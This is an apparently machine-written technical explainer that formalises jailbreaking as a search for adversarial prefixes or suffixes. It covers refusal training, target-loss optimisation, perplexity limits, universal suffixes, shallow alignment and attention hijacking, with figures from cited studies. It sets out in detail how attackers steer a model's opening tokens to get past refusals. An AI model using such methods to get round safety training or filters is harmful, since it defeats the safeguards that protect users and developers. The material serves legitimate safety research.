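# Jailbreaks as a search for an adversarial prefix or suffix: the formal model

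## Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People first found jailbreaks by hand, rewriting a disallowed request until the model complied. More recently, researchers have also treated jailbreaking as a search problem. They keep the request fixed and look for a string of text that gets the model to answer when added before the request (a prefix) or after it (a suffix). This formulation lets them study mathematically how hard the string is to find if it must also look like ordinary prose, and whether any defence could guarantee that no such string exists.

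### How a model produces a response

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, and V is the length of that list, usually between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each of the V tokens comes next. This probability is usually written p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". A program then chooses either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The loop stops when the program chooses a special token that marks the end of the response.

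A response is therefore a chain of single choices, and its probability is a product. Let x be the user's request and y a response of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, use the standard formula, which in this notation reads:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Even a good long response has a tiny probability, because nearly every token multiplies in another number below one. Each token's probability also depends on all the tokens before it. A response that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that begins with "Sure, here is" will probably continue as an answer, which is why attackers care so much about the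 first few tokens.

In a chat product, the request sits inside a longer prompt. The prompt starts with the developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The formula omits the system prompt and markers for brevity. Users control only their own text, so any string an attacker adds must go there.

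### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from the internet, and a model with no other training will often answer a disallowed request much as it would any other. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) describes the main methods. In the simplest, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with safe responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. Another method uses pairs of responses labelled better and worse to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses in line with the labels. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model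 and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

All of these methods change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and so they change p. They make refusal tokens likely after a disallowed request and answer tokens unlikely. But an answer is still possible, and the training examples cover only a small part of what a user might type.

Kim and colleagues tested suffix attacks against a simple rule that the model must never output the word "purple". They had ChatGPT generate 3,552 questions that invite the word, and set some aside for testing. Before training, three small open models avoided "purple" on 11 to 15% of the test questions. After direct preference optimisation, all three avoided it on every test question. The researchers then searched for suffixes to add to the questions, and with these the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.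 Because the rule is unambiguous, disagreement about what counts as harmful cannot explain the failure.

In a survey, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that newer models resist plainly harmful requests better than the models of that period. They also concluded that a model can reliably refuse direct requests and still comply with an adversarial prompt. Their experiments used two small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

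A developer can also write the rule into the system prompt and leave the weights alone. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used a system prompt to tell three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model not to answer mathematics questions. The method is easy, but its results were uneven. The smallest model refused 69.5% of the questions, the middle one 99.6% and the largest 78.3%.

A refusal can also come from a filter, a separate program that many systems use to check prompts before they reach the model, responses before they reach the user, or both. If the filter blocks either one, the user gets a refusal even when the model would have answered, and often cannot tell which part of the system produced it. An output filter for the purple rule is easy to build because it only has to look for one word, and Kim and colleagues found that it worked where training had failed. Real policies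 are harder to enforce this way because the filter has to recognise harmful text in all its forms.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained about. By his definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak is an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside a model, while a prompt injection exploits an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt.

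In practice, the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who wants the disallowed answer, while a typical prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger. If the model follows it, the third party has hijacked the model through text the user never wrote. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this indirect prompt injection and defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, who intends to get around restrictions on the model's output.

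Sources differ on how to separate jailbreaks from prompt injections. An earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, from January 2024, treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak if it gets past an explicit safety policy, but not if it only redirects a permitted task. The search for a prefix or suffix is a jailbreak under any of these definitions, as long as the same person supplies both the request and the added string and wants the request answered.

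### What the attacker can see

How an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, which let the attacker compute its gradients. A gradient measures how much a slight change to each number entering a computation would change the result. An attacker can use it to pick out promising changes to a prompt without trying every one. Anyone with the hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights.

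An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and works by sending a prompt, reading the response and trying again. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also allows the black-box attacker a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect and practise on. Vassilev and colleagues call the range of cases between black-box and white-box access grey-box. Query-only access also varies, since some services return token probabilities along with the text, which give a search far more information than a refusal alone.

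White-box tests assume a very strong attacker. Vassilev and colleagues justify them as a way to learn how a system performs in the worst case. The tests are also relevant to closed systems because attacks can transfer, meaning that a string found on one model can also work on another.

### From altered images to automated suffixes

Searching for inputs that make a model fail is an older idea than chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. It became a large research field after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that barely visible changes to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

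Researchers used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image's pixel values that would make a network return a wrong label chosen in advance. When they added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still classified 51% correctly. The changes found by optimisation were less than a tenth as large and reduced accuracy to zero. A model can therefore appear robust to random noise and still fail on inputs found by search. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, including some networks trained on entirely different data.

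*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of adversarial images to many tiny changes adding up. Each number in the image is shifted by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the weight that multiplies it, so all the shifts push the output the same way. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the total effect is εmn. With ε at 0.007 and 150,000 inputs, the total is 1,050 times the average weight size, although each pixel value moves by less than one percent of its range. For a neural network, which is only roughly linear, the signs come from a single gradient, so the method needs white-box access. Research on the image problem continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

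Each of these changes was designed for one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported a single small change that fooled a classifier on most natural images and also worked against other networks. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Text has no exact counterpart to an invisible change, because any change to a token makes it a different token. They therefore kept the input intact and searched for a short sequence of tokens that would work when added to the start or end of any input. Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search used white-box access, but the trigger phrases also worked on models not used in the search. With the same method, they found prefixes that led GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce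 racist text after harmless user input.

People wrote the first jailbreaks of safety-trained chatbots by hand, with little help from this research. Vassilev and colleagues sort them into two families. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance through role-play. Others put the request into a form that the model can handle but that its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. Writing these jailbreaks took ingenuity. Zou and colleagues note that some earlier researchers had tried automatic search and failed to generate reliable attacks, and they attribute much of the difficulty to tokens being discrete.

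Their own paper, from July 2023, largely removed that obstacle. They used gradients from open models to search for one suffix that would work on many requests and several models at once. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot, the attack elicited 99 of 100 harmful test behaviours. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers could query but not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, and the rates are no guide to current ones. The form of the attack has lasted. The attacker leaves the request intact, adds a string, and uses a numerical score to guide the search. The paper's score did not require the suffix to read like language.

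### A harmless request to work with

Researchers can study jailbreaks without handling dangerous material by training a model to refuse something harmless. Nikolić and colleagues chose mathematics. In addition to using system prompts, they fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on questions paired with refusals until each refused about 95% of a set of school maths problems, then ran known jailbreaks to see whether the models would answer again. Anyone can check a maths answer, whereas it may take an expert to judge the response to a dangerous request.

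Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all arithmetic. The request *x* is "What is 17 + 25?" When a user sends *x* alone, the model responds "I'm sorry, I can't help with arithmetic." An attacker then appends a string *a* to the unchanged request, and the model responds "Sure, 17 + 25 is 42."

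## The problem stated: model, guard and added string

The arithmetic example already contains the whole formal problem. A model M refuses the request x, and an attacker looks for a string a that changes the outcome while x stays as it is. Write x ⊕ a for the prompt that results from adding a to x. The problem then reads:

Given a disallowed request x with G(x) = 0, find a string a such that the response y = M(x ⊕ a) meets three conditions:

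- G(x ⊕ a) = 1
- D(x, y) = 1
- perplexity(a) ≤ τ

The guard G is the system's actual decision, equal to 1 if the system complies and 0 if it refuses, whether that decision comes from the model's training or from a separate filter. The policy D is an ideal rule for what the system should withhold, with D(x, y) = 1 if the response y fulfills the disallowed request x. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so ordinary prose scores low and random characters score high. The attacker's string may have a perplexity of at most τ.

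In the example, the model apologizes in response to x, which means that G(x) = 0. Once a is added, the model gives the sum, which means that G(x ⊕ a) = 1 and D(x, y) = 1. If a also reads like something a person might type, the attacker has solved the problem.

### What each condition does

The request must be one that the system refuses when it is sent without the added string. The definition in *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) requires the altered prompt to produce an unsafe response and the original prompt to produce a safe one. Otherwise, requests that the model would have answered anyway count as successes for the attack. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, both unaltered and rewritten with known jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.08% of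 the responses to unaltered requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, so more than half of the unsafe responses under attack could be compliance that needed no jailbreak.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) shows the same problem on a smaller scale. According to one of their judges, the open model Vicuna complied with 12 of 50 unaltered requests, and Zou and colleagues' suffix search raised this only to 17.

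The policy must also forbid x. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers an acceptable request has not failed, so adding a string to that request cannot produce a jailbreak.

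D compares the response with the original request x, without the added string. Suppose the attacker appends "On second thoughts, just tell me what a plus sign looks like", and the model describes a small cross. The response answers the combined prompt, but the attacker still doesn't know the sum, so D(x, y) = 0. Xu and colleagues give a related reason for judging against the original: an attack may reword the request so much that the new prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues follow the same rule for disguised requests and give their evaluators the original as context.

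If y is the text that reaches the user, D(x, y) = 1 already implies that the system complied, so the condition on G is redundant. Both conditions are needed when y is a draft that a filter can still block. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that can only be queried, describes a system that sends each prompt to the model and the defence at the same time, so the model can write a forbidden answer that the user never sees. The attacker's objective in *DoubtProbe* is therefore the probability that the defence passes the prompt and a judge finds the response harmful. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of conditions for filters on prompts and filters on outputs. It also reports separately how many attempts get past the filter and how many end in a harmful response.

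With y as the model's draft, all four combinations can occur:

| | D(x, y) = 0 | D(x, y) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **G = 0** | The model apologises and gives no sum. | The model writes "42", and a filter blocks it. |
| **G = 1** | The model chats about plus signs and gives no sum. | The user receives "42". This is a jailbreak. |

The perplexity condition is the only one that restricts the string itself. Without it, a search can return a run of symbols that no person would type and that a simple filter could catch.

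### Policy, guard and judge

A jailbreak is an input on which guard and policy disagree, even though both functions equal 1. D = 1 means that the system should have withheld the response, and G = 1 means that the system let it through.

Researchers who want to count jailbreaks need a third function, because nobody can look up the value of D. Chouldechova and colleagues call the policy an "oracle" and suggest thinking of it as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates the stated rules. In experiments, researchers replace it with a judge, J(x, y), which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. They report J's outputs but want to draw conclusions about D.

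Developers face a similar gap when they build a defence. Kim and colleagues divide the work into two stages, defining unsafe output and enforcing that definition. The true boundary is hard to write down, so the developer works with an approximation. An attacker can exploit either stage. Suppose the developer of the arithmetic model approximates "no sums" as "no digits". An attacker who gets "forty-two" has exploited the definition, even if the system enforces it perfectly, while one who gets "42" has exploited the enforcement.

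Papers often merge two of these three functions. Most often, they use the guard in place of the policy when counting successes, so any response without a refusal counts as a jailbreak. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticises earlier automated evaluations for this and finds that, compared with human judgement, they greatly overstate how well jailbreaks work.

Nguyen and colleagues show how large the error can be. One of the eight attacks they tested translates each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the responses back. They tried 50 requests on each of three models. When they counted every response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). When a language model instead scored whether the responses were specific and convincing, 4 counted as successes (2.7%). The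 attack ranked first of the eight by the first measure and last by the second. They then read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, so the guard had not refused but the response contained no forbidden answer.

Treating non-refusal as success can also mislead an attacker. Some automated searches stop as soon as refusal phrases disappear from the response. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, use this as a defence by training a model to give a harmless response that contains no refusal when certain rare tokens appear in the suffix. The search then stops before it finds anything useful to the attacker.

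The opposite error occurs when a response opens with a refusal but goes on to help. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for checking responses against written policies, calls this a "refusal sandwich". A judge that looks only for an apology would record a refusal, even though the model complied with the request and broke the policy.

Other papers treat the judge as if it were the policy. *SelfDefend* (2024) explicitly assumes in its threat model that its judge correctly identifies successful jailbreaks. This assumption simplifies the definition, but no available judge is that accurate. For example, the automated evaluators that Maple and colleagues used flagged 37.9% of safe responses as violations. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, argue that a perfect judge would solve the jailbreak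 problem, because a developer could run it on every response and block whatever it flagged.

A guard that always refuses is also a poor match for the policy. If G = 0 for every prompt, the search problem has no solution and the system is perfectly safe by this definition. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. The formal problem has no term for harmless requests, so it cannot penalise a guard for refusing them.

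Even when the three functions are kept separate, researchers have to choose a policy. Maple and colleagues trace some of their failures to reproduce published success rates to this choice. Depending on the study, success may mean that the model didn't explicitly refuse, that it made a substantive attempt, or that it fulfilled the harmful purpose of the request. The last is closest to D as defined here.

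Their own benchmark uses a broader rule. It gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for giving material help. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, a 2 on either makes the response a violation. A response that praises a crime without explaining how to commit it would count, even though D(x, y) = 0 if the user had asked for instructions.

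### How published definitions differ

Kim and colleagues define the policy by a set of unsafe outputs. An attack succeeds if the response belongs to that set, whatever the user asked. This suits their test rule, under which the model must never output "purple". The attacker's task is to choose an unsafe string and then find a prompt that produces it. The strength of a defence is the share of attack prompts that still give safe outputs. A defence is supposed to hold against every attack, so its score against any single attack is only an upper bound on its strength.

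But a set of outputs can't express the arithmetic policy. "42" is a forbidden answer to "What is 17 + 25?" and a good answer to a question about a bus number. Putting "42" in the set would block both answers, and leaving it out would permit both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that safety can depend on the prompt, but they study only outputs that are harmful in any context. When the danger of an answer depends on the question, D needs both x and y.

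In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also use a set of harmful outputs and let the attacker choose all the text that comes before. The attacker's goal is to make a harmful continuation as probable as possible. This definition stays close to how a language model works, since the probability of the continuation is the usual product over tokens. But it has no separate symbol for the request x, so it can't distinguish adding a string to x from replacing x altogether. It also has no guard and no perplexity limit.

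Xu and colleagues start from a harmful prompt and let the attacker apply any transformation T to it. The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the response fulfils the original intent. Adding a string is the special case T(x) = x ⊕ a, and the definition also covers translation, role-play and complete rewriting. This is the best published version for a survey of all attacks. It is less useful for asking how hard a search is, because T has no stated size and the result need not resemble ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues also begin with a general transformation, but they require it to preserve the intent of the request and set a hard perplexity limit that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. Their version is the closest published match to the problem stated here.

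Restricting the attacker to a suffix of fixed length makes it possible to calculate the size of the search space. In the version by Du and colleagues, the attacker chooses k tokens from the vocabulary, and a yes-or-no indicator records whether the response is a successful jailbreak for the original question. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ suffixes. With 100,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, there are 10¹⁰⁰, too many to try them all. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) uses a similar indicator that equals 1 if the response violates a safety policy. Neither version limits perplexity. A yes-or-no indicator gives a search very little guidance, since a string that almost succeeds gets the same 0 as one that does nothing.

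Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, replace the indicator with a number to minimise. In the notation used here, it is:

loss = target loss + λ × (−log q(a | x))

The target loss is low when the model is likely to begin with a chosen compliant opening. In the second term, q(a | x) is the probability that another language model assigns to the added string after the request, and the weight λ sets how much readability matters. This version can rank near misses and trade off effect against fluency. A low loss doesn't establish that a string is a jailbreak, because the guard may not comply and the response may not contain the answer.

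The penalty also differs from a perplexity limit. Perplexity averages over tokens, while the penalty sums over them and so grows with length. With natural logarithms, a fluent 20-token string of perplexity 50 has a penalty of 20 × ln 50, about 78. A strange two-token string of perplexity 1,000 has a penalty of 2 × ln 1,000, about 14. The strange string has the lower penalty, but a perplexity limit of τ = 100 would exclude it and admit the fluent one.

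### Prefixes, suffixes and universal strings

The attacker can add a string a after the request x (a suffix), a string a before x (a prefix), or a pair of strings with x in the middle. The two-sided version is the most general, because either string can be empty. Boreiko and colleagues test both a plain suffix attack and one that places the request and a suffix found by search inside a fixed template.

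In this literature, "prefix" can also mean the first words of the model's response, which the attacker writes in a prefilling attack and the model then continues. Fang and colleagues found that ten prefilled tokens led an undefended Llama model to comply with 81.5% of harmful requests, while a suffix search succeeded on 7% of a different set. The comparison is rough, but it shows that prefilling gives an attacker a considerable advantage. Xu and colleagues and Boreiko and colleagues both exclude prefilling. It is also outside the present problem because the attacker here can add text only to the user's turn.

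So far the attacker has looked for one string for one request. A universal string works on many requests. To make "many" precise, let Q be a distribution over disallowed requests, which says how likely each request is to come up. Rajput and Subramanyam define the violation rate of a string, which here becomes:

R(a) = the probability, for x drawn from Q, that G(x ⊕ a) = 1 and D(x, y) = 1

If a string succeeds on 30 of 40 requests drawn from Q, the estimate of R(a) is 0.75. Universality is therefore a matter of degree. The rate depends on both the string and the distribution, so a string that does well on school arithmetic may fail on calculus.

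Finding one good universal string is at least as hard as finding a separate string for each request. Suppose Q contains two equally likely requests, and the attacker has two candidate strings, one that works only on the first request and one that works only on the second. An attacker who can choose a string for each request succeeds on both, but the best single string has a success rate of 0.5. In general, the average success rate of a single string can't exceed the average of the best rates for each request. A universal string still has a practical advantage, because the attacker can search once and reuse the result.

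Paulus and colleagues state the universal problem as finding the one string that gives the lowest total of their loss over a set of requests. The total is easier to search than R(a), but the two can favour different strings, because a string can lower the total by making an already successful request even easier, which doesn't raise the rate. Paulus and colleagues give this version only as background, and their own method generates a separate suffix for each request because a universal one can't adapt its grammar or meaning. A phrase that follows naturally from one question may read oddly after another, which makes a perplexity limit harder to meet if the score depends on the request.

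The last variant concerns the model's output. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same response and a string either works or fails. If it draws tokens at random, the string has a probability of working:

s(x, a) = the probability, over responses y to x ⊕ a, that G = 1 and D(x, y) = 1

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives both forms for general prompts. The first is to find a prompt whose response satisfies the judge, and the second is to make such a response as probable as possible. The second form uses a supremum, or least upper bound, instead of a maximum because there are infinitely many possible prompts, and the probability may approach a value that no prompt reaches. Du and colleagues can use a maximum because there are only finitely many suffixes of k tokens.

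Random outputs also make the starting condition, G(x) = 0, ambiguous. A model may refuse x on one draw and answer it on the next, in which case the condition has to specify how often the model refuses.

### A search over nine candidates

In a small example, the request is still "What is 17 + 25?", and the attacker may append exactly two tokens from a vocabulary of "please", "now" and the nonsense word "zib". This gives 3² = 9 candidates. The table lists made-up values for each candidate's probability of compliance, s(x, a), and its perplexity. The limit is τ = 100.

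| Added string a | Probability of compliance | Perplexity | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| please please | 0.04 | 100 | Yes |
| please now | 0.12 | 50 | Yes |
| please zib | 0.55 | 1,000 | No |
| now please | 0.07 | 40 | Yes |
| now now | 0.21 | 80 | Yes |
| now zib | 0.38 | 2,000 | No |
| zib please | 0.33 | 500 | No |
| zib now | 0.83 | 1,000 | No |
| zib zib | 0.64 | 2,500 | No |

Without the perplexity condition, the attacker would choose "zib now", which works 83% of the time but has ten times the allowed perplexity. Only the four strings without "zib" are admissible, and the best of them, "now now", works 21% of the time. The condition therefore reduces the attacker's best success rate by about three quarters.

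Whether the problem has a solution depends on what counts as success. If the attacker only wants the best admissible string, "now now" is the solution. If the string has to work at least half the time, three of the nine candidates qualify, but all three exceed the limit, so the problem has no solution at τ = 100. Raising the limit to 500 admits "zib please", but the best admissible success probability is still only 0.33. At 1,000, "zib now" becomes admissible and the problem has a solution. Loosening the limit never hurts the attacker, because every string allowed before remains available.

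The table also shows why a penalty is a poor substitute for a limit. Suppose the attacker minimises −ln s(x, a) + λ × 2 ln(perplexity), following the general form that Paulus and colleagues use. The factor of 2 is the number of tokens in each string. With λ = 0.1, "zib now" has the lowest total, but it breaks the limit. With λ = 0.5, the lowest is "now now", the correct answer. With λ = 1, it is "please now", which is well within the limit but works only 12% of the time. The attacker would have to tune λ to find the answer that the hard limit gives directly.

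With nine candidates, the attacker can test every one. Real searches can involve something like 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, too many to test, so the attacker needs a score that indicates which to try next.

### What the model leaves out

The formal model keeps the request x fixed, so it excludes attacks that reword it. Paulus and colleagues note that an attacker could make other changes that preserve the meaning, but they use suffixes for simplicity. A role-play template often consists of text before and after the request, so the two-sided version can cover it. A translation or an encoding replaces x, so it falls outside every version.

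Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that wrapped the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct instructions to override the rules, and small alterations to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. Framing the request worked better than disguising its text. The exact attacks are confidential and the evaluators made many errors, so the figures support only a broad ranking.

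A more serious omission is that the formal model leaves out conversations of several turns. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that split a forbidden request into less harmful questions, and others that start with an innocent topic and move gradually towards the forbidden one. An attacker might ask the arithmetic model for the first digit of the sum in one turn and the second digit in the next. Neither response fulfils the request x, so D(x, y) = 0 both times, yet the user ends up with the answer. The formal model could capture this only if the policy applied to the whole conversation and the attacker chose a plan for what to type after each response.

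Images pose a different problem because a string's perplexity doesn't measure whether a picture looks normal. *DoubtProbe* and the MLCommons benchmark both exclude attacks through images.

Agents, meaning models that use tools to act on a user's behalf, can also break the policy without writing anything forbidden. An arithmetic agent might enter 42 in a spreadsheet and report only that it has finished. Checking y against the policy would reveal no violation, so D would have to account for the agent's actions and their effects. Maple and colleagues mention WASP, a benchmark for web agents, which distinguishes between diverting an agent from its task and completing the attacker's goal. This distinction resembles the one between guard and policy, since an agent can abandon its instructions and still fail to do what the attacker wants.

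The formal model also keeps the system itself fixed. Boreiko and colleagues state that their attacker can't remove the system prompt or change the markers around the user's text. Someone with the weights of an open model can change M itself. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko study attacks that do this by switching off the small groups of artificial neurons on which refusals depend, without needing an added string.

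The conditions don't limit the effort spent finding a string, so one that takes a year of computing to find solves the problem as well as one that takes a minute. Boreiko and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations that each attack needs and report them next to its success rate.

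## From a yes-or-no goal to a loss that can be searched

A yes-or-no goal gives a search almost no direction, because a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. If an attacker tries a thousand strings on the arithmetic model and it refuses every time, the attacker knows little more about what to try next than at the start.

Blind guessing works only if successful strings are common. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A few hundred guesses would probably be enough if one string in a hundred worked, but if only one in 10²⁰ works, the attacker needs some indication of which strings are better than others.

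The ideal score would be s(x, a), the probability that the model complies and gives the forbidden answer. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, call the corresponding goal the oracle objective. To calculate s(x, a) exactly, the attacker would have to add up the probabilities of every successful response, and there are far too many. The attacker could instead estimate it by sampling responses and counting successes. But if a string works once in 10,000 draws, a batch of 1,000 responses will usually contain no successes, and the estimate is zero again. Someone also has to judge each response, which can be hundreds of tokens long.

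### The target loss

Attackers usually settle for something easier to measure. They choose an opening that a compliant response might have, such as "Sure, 17 + 25 is", and calculate how likely the model is to begin with it. If the opening t has m tokens, the target loss of a string a is:

L(a) = −log p(t | x ⊕ a) = −[log p(t₁ | x ⊕ a) + … + log p(tₘ | x ⊕ a, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

Suppose the target has three tokens, and with one string the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole target then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.02. With another string, only the first token's probability changes, falling to 0.01, and the loss rises to 4.93.

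The loss can improve long before the response does. If a small change to the second string raises the first probability from 0.01 to 0.05, the model will still begin some other way at least 19 times out of 20, and the attacker will probably see another refusal. But the loss falls from 4.93 to 3.32, so the attacker knows to keep the change. The loss also takes little compute. Because the attacker has written the target in advance, the model can score all of its tokens in one pass, and nobody has to generate or judge a response.

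An attacker who used a full answer as the target would need to know that answer already, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack*. Zou and colleagues note that a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker wrote down may not be the one the model is most likely to give. A target of just "Sure" specifies too little. A string that told the model to forget the sum and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely but leave the attacker without an answer. Zou and colleagues therefore used an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. Paulus and colleagues divide each token's term in the loss by the token's position in the target, so the second token counts half as much as the first and the third counts a third as much.

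A simple inequality shows how the target loss relates to the attacker's real goal. Let r be the probability that a response goes on to give the forbidden answer once it has begun with t. Then:

s(x, a) ≥ p(t | x ⊕ a) × r

It is an inequality because the model might also comply after some other opening. With p = 0.36 and r = 0.9, the string works at least 32% of the time. With r = 0.1, the same loss guarantees only 3.6%. Lowering the loss raises p, but the loss does not measure r, so the method depends on the model usually going on to comply after it produces the target opening.

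### Why the opening matters so much

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The next experiment used base models, which have had no safety training, and supplied the first words of their responses. The base version of Llama 2 normally gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from pretraining to continue a refusal once it had begun, so a developer can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its responses.

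To check whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q, by summing P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, "I" and "Sure", and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 while the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.3) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.7), or about 1.14. If both models give the same probabilities at a later position, the divergence is zero. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

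Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and they trace it to the training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people hardly ever write example responses that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on responses it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has no chance to penalise what would come next. As the researchers supplied more tokens from the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

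These models are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence. It also proposes a defence that trains the model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it responds. After this training, the divergence was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. This suggests that the shallow pattern comes from how developers train models and that they can change it.

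Qi and colleagues' results explain why an attacker would want to control the opening, but not how an added string does so. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined the models' internals to find out. They used Zou and colleagues' method to find 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

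Language models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Only a few markers, which end the user's turn and open the model's, separate the suffix from the response. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these markers in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and almost all of the attacks failed. When they instead blocked attention from the suffix to the first words of the response, only occasional attacks failed. They also took 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one successful and one not, and copied the attention outputs at the markers from the successful prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

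They next measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last marker, scaled so that the contributions add up to 1. Averaged over the upper half of the model's layers, the suffixes found by search contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including a handwritten jailbreak, and the request itself contributed very little. Suffixes with larger contributions also tended to work on more requests. This is more than a correlation, because changing the search to favour large contributions made the suffixes more universal, by up to five times in some cases, and suppressing the effect inside the model reduced attack success by at least half.

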